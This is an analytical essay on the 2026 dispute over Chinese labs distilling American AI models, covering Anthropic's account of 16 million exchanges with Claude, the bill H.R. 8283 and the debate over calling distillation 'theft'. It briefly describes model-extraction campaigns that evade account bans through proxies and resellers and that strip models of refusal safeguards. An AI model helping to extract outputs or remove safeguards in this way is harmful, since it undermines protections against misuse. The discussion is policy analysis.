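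Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way. Academics also distil commercial models, and most people in the field accept this as long as the researchers aren't building a competing product.

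AI companies object when a competitor distills their models, because the competitor gets much of the benefit of their research at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic also warned that a distilled model probably won't keep the original model's safeguards, such as those against helping someone develop a bioweapon, and argued that distillation undermines American export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to slow Chinese labs down. Anthropic already supported those controls, so its accusation also helped the case for them.

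### Sixteen million exchanges

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China accusing DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, of trying to "free-ride" on what OpenAI and its American competitors had built, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). *The New York Times* had used the same verb about OpenAI in its 2023 complaint. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used the stronger verb "stole" to describe the memo's accusation in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

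On February 23, Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or less than 1%. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

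These figures come from Anthropic, the accuser, though it explained how it identified the labs. It used internet addresses and account data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff, and other companies confirmed some of the findings. The figures don't show how much the rivals' models improved. Toner thought distillation gave Chinese labs at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

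### From a committee vote to a cybersecurity warning

On April 15, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283. It would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign organisations that conduct "model extraction attacks" on American models, and would require a public list of the attackers. The Commerce Department would then consider putting them on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them, and the president could freeze their American assets. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and affect very few people or organisations.

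The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22 by 43 votes to 0. The next day the White House issued a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with the companies and to explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. He named no companies, according to Defense One (2026).

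The NSA, CISA and FBI did so in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, which goes well beyond Toner's estimate. The agencies may have secret evidence, but their published argument rests largely on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the labs valued the outputs but don't establish that they depended on them.

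Some details in the advisory are also odd. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download and adapt.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' growing use of Chinese models. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing those who extract them.

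The full House does not seem to have voted on H.R. 8283 itself. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, reported in the summary of a July article that the House had passed the bill, but the full article mentioned only the committee's vote. PolicySoup's undated tracking page, *H.R. 8283 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, lists the bill as still in committee. On November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it.

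In June Huizenga offered the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its version of the bill in July on a mostly party-line vote (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026), but it is unclear whether it had accepted Huizenga's amendment.

### "Theft" in the title, "extraction" in the text

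| Date in 2026 | Who | Words for the conduct |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | "Free-ride" |
| February | Anthropic | "Illicitly extract", "attacks" |
| April | Sponsors of H.R. 8283 | "Theft" in the title, "model extraction attack" in the text |
| April | White House memorandum | Campaigns "to distill", "malicious exploitation" |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | "Extraction", "malicious" distillation |
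| November | House committees | "Stolen intelligence" in the foreword, "extracted" in the findings |

Officials who had to describe the conduct precisely mostly wrote "extraction". The three agencies also called distillation "a legitimate and useful technique", as Anthropic had. "Theft" and "steal" appeared where politicians and editors wanted attention. Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said in the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026) that China was "deliberately trying to steal AI models". Kratsios also used "steal", according to Ticong's *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to 'Steal American AI'* (2026).

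Some reporters took this to mean a break-in. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. But the memorandum, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, describes labs that misrepresented who they were, using proxy accounts to evade detection and prompts to get models to reveal proprietary information.

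On the day of the committee vote, Toner told senators at a hearing called "Stealth Stealing" that nobody can "steal" a model wholesale by distilling it. A thief would need the file that holds the model's parameters, or weights, which for a leading model probably takes up several terabytes. She also gave examples of real theft. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, and in January 2026 a court convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, over confidential files, many of them about Google's chips. H.R. 8283 blurs this distinction, because its opening section lists "model weights" among the things that foreigners acquire through extraction attacks.

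Huxiu used a much milder term for the same conduct in its headline, reporting that America planned to crack down on AI *hao yangmao*. The phrase literally means "plucking sheep's wool" and is slang for exploiting free offers and discounts. An American reader of "theft" and a Chinese reader of "wool-plucking" would probably start with quite different ideas of how serious the conduct is.

The bill's definition of an attack covers more than fake accounts. Extraction counts as an attack if it gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training another model on the outputs. A foreign lab that signed up under its real name and paid for its access could therefore be an attacker if it ignored the terms. An American company that did the same could not be listed, because the bill applies only to foreign attackers. The bill also protects only American owners, so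 an American company could distil a Chinese model without consequences under the bill.

### The charge of inconsistency

By early 2025, critics were pointing out that the distillation OpenAI complained about was very similar to what it had done to authors. In both cases, a company takes text that somebody else produced at great expense, uses it without permission to adjust a model's parameters, and ends up with a competing product. Anthropic still has Claude after another company copies its answers, just as a novelist still has her novel after a company trains on it. If a model learns when it trains on her book, as AI companies argue, then a Chinese model also learns when it trains on Claude's answers. The comparison with education fits distillation even better, since engineers already call the two models teacher and student.

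The Chinese labs look better than the American companies in two respects. They seem to have paid for at least some of their access, since the three agencies describe them buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Anthropic paid nothing for its pirated books until the authors sued. The labs also took less material that clearly belonged to anyone. American copyright protects a novel but not text that a machine produced without a human author. A model's outputs usually aren't trade secrets either, as Huxiu notes, although Toner thinks trade secret law might apply if distillation let a rival recreate a company's training data.

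Defenders of the companies can reply that the labs lied to get the outputs. Opening thousands of accounts under false identities involves deception, which buying a novel and learning from it does not. Maldonado takes roughly this view in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, arguing that Congress should target account fraud combined with systematic extraction and leave distillation itself alone.

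This is a good reply, but it makes "fraud" a better word than "theft". It also distinguishes distillation clearly from scanning books that were bought, as Anthropic did, but less clearly from downloading millions of books from pirate sites, as Anthropic and Meta did, or from crawling articles in secret, as publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft did. A company that downloaded a pirated novel did not lie to the novelist, but it got the copy from someone who had no right to supply it.

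The companies can also point out that customers who open an account accept terms of service that forbid using the outputs to train a competitor. Buying a novel involves no such agreement, so a company can consistently hold that anyone may learn from a text unless they have agreed not to.

People don't normally call a breach of contract theft, though. A landlord can evict a tenant who sublets a flat in breach of the lease, but nobody says the tenant stole the flat. Maldonado adds that federal sanctions shouldn't depend on terms of service, because these are private contracts that vary between providers, change often and forbid many harmless things. Many news sites' terms also forbid AI training. An AI company can answer that its customers actively accept its terms, while courts often doubt that someone accepts a website's terms merely by visiting it.

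That answer is legally defensible but rather hard on authors. If only a contract can forbid learning, only people who can sell their work through an account can forbid it. An AI company can require every user to log in and agree to conditions, but a novelist can't do that if she wants bookshops and libraries to stock her book. A "no AI training" notice on the copyright page doesn't create a contract with the reader.

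National security is the strongest reason for the government to act against distillation, but it is not a reason to call distillation "theft". If Anthropic had willingly sold the same outputs to a Chinese military laboratory, the danger would be just as great, though nothing would have been stolen. The administration, which holds that training on copyrighted works is lawful, has used the security argument both to defend and to condemn training on other people's material. In September 2026 the Justice Department cited national security in defending OpenAI's training on news articles, and the three agencies cited a threat to American technological leadership in condemning Chinese training on OpenAI's outputs. Both positions help American AI companies, so they are consistent as industrial policy, but they can't both follow from a general rule about copying.

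The charge of inconsistency therefore fits some speakers better than others. Anthropic based its complaint on fraud and broken terms, and did not call the labs thieves. The charge fits OpenAI better, because "free-ride" means benefiting from someone else's investment without paying for it, which is what the *Times* says OpenAI did. It best fits politicians who call distillation "theft" but training "learning".

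A fair charge of hypocrisy doesn't make distillation harmless. Even if Anthropic wronged the novelist, a lab that deceives Anthropic still does wrong. A novelist who thinks copying without consent is theft has good reason to condemn both, and she could add that some of what the labs got from Claude was originally hers.

Maldonado sees a different inconsistency in the government's own conduct. The Defense Department wants AI models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work, which creates pressure to train around the refusals built into commercial models. She considers distilling a lawfully licensed model entirely different from fraud, but wants the government to explain how its own practice would comply with the standards in H.R. 8283.

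### Why few people objected to the word

When Josh Hawley accused American companies of theft at a July 2025 hearing, a law professor there defended their legal position, and the administration soon took their side. The Chinese labs had no comparable defender in Washington. Toner corrected the word "steal" but agreed the evidence against the labs was strong. Most other participants wanted the government to do more. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed H.R. 8283, and IAPS, the think tank that published *AI Distillation Attacks*, thought neither the White House nor Congress had gone far enough. Maldonado found four faults in the bill but still called the conduct "model theft".

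The accused labs have no voters in the United States, and a member of Congress who defends them risks looking soft on China. The victims are American companies that can brief committees and supply evidence. Lawmakers had also been accusing China of stealing technology long before anyone distilled a chatbot, so the word was already familiar. Huizenga could put "theft" in his bill's title, while the sponsors of the TRAIN and COPIED Acts, which target American companies, chose neutral words. In October another bipartisan group proposed federal guidance on distillation attacks, and one sponsor said such attacks reward stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

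The two sets of bills differ in too many other ways to show that the word "theft" works when the accused is foreign. H.R. 8283 mostly orders reports and gives the president powers that he doesn't have to use. Hawley's bill would let authors collect triple profits from some of the country's largest companies. A bill against Chinese technology companies might well have won a unanimous committee vote under a less dramatic title.

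The two failed bills of 2011 and 2012 suggest that organised opposition matters more than the nationality of the accused. Both bills mainly targeted foreign websites to protect American studios and record companies, and one had "theft" in its full name. But American internet companies would have had to help block the sites, and they organised a protest that stopped both bills.

H.R. 8283 could gain opponents in the same way. American cloud providers would have to check their customers against the government's lists, and industry groups have already complained about that burden, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Sanctions could also affect American companies that have built products on Chinese models. These companies, which the House committees found range from start-ups to the Fortune 500, would have a commercial reason to argue that distillation is an ordinary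 way to train a model.
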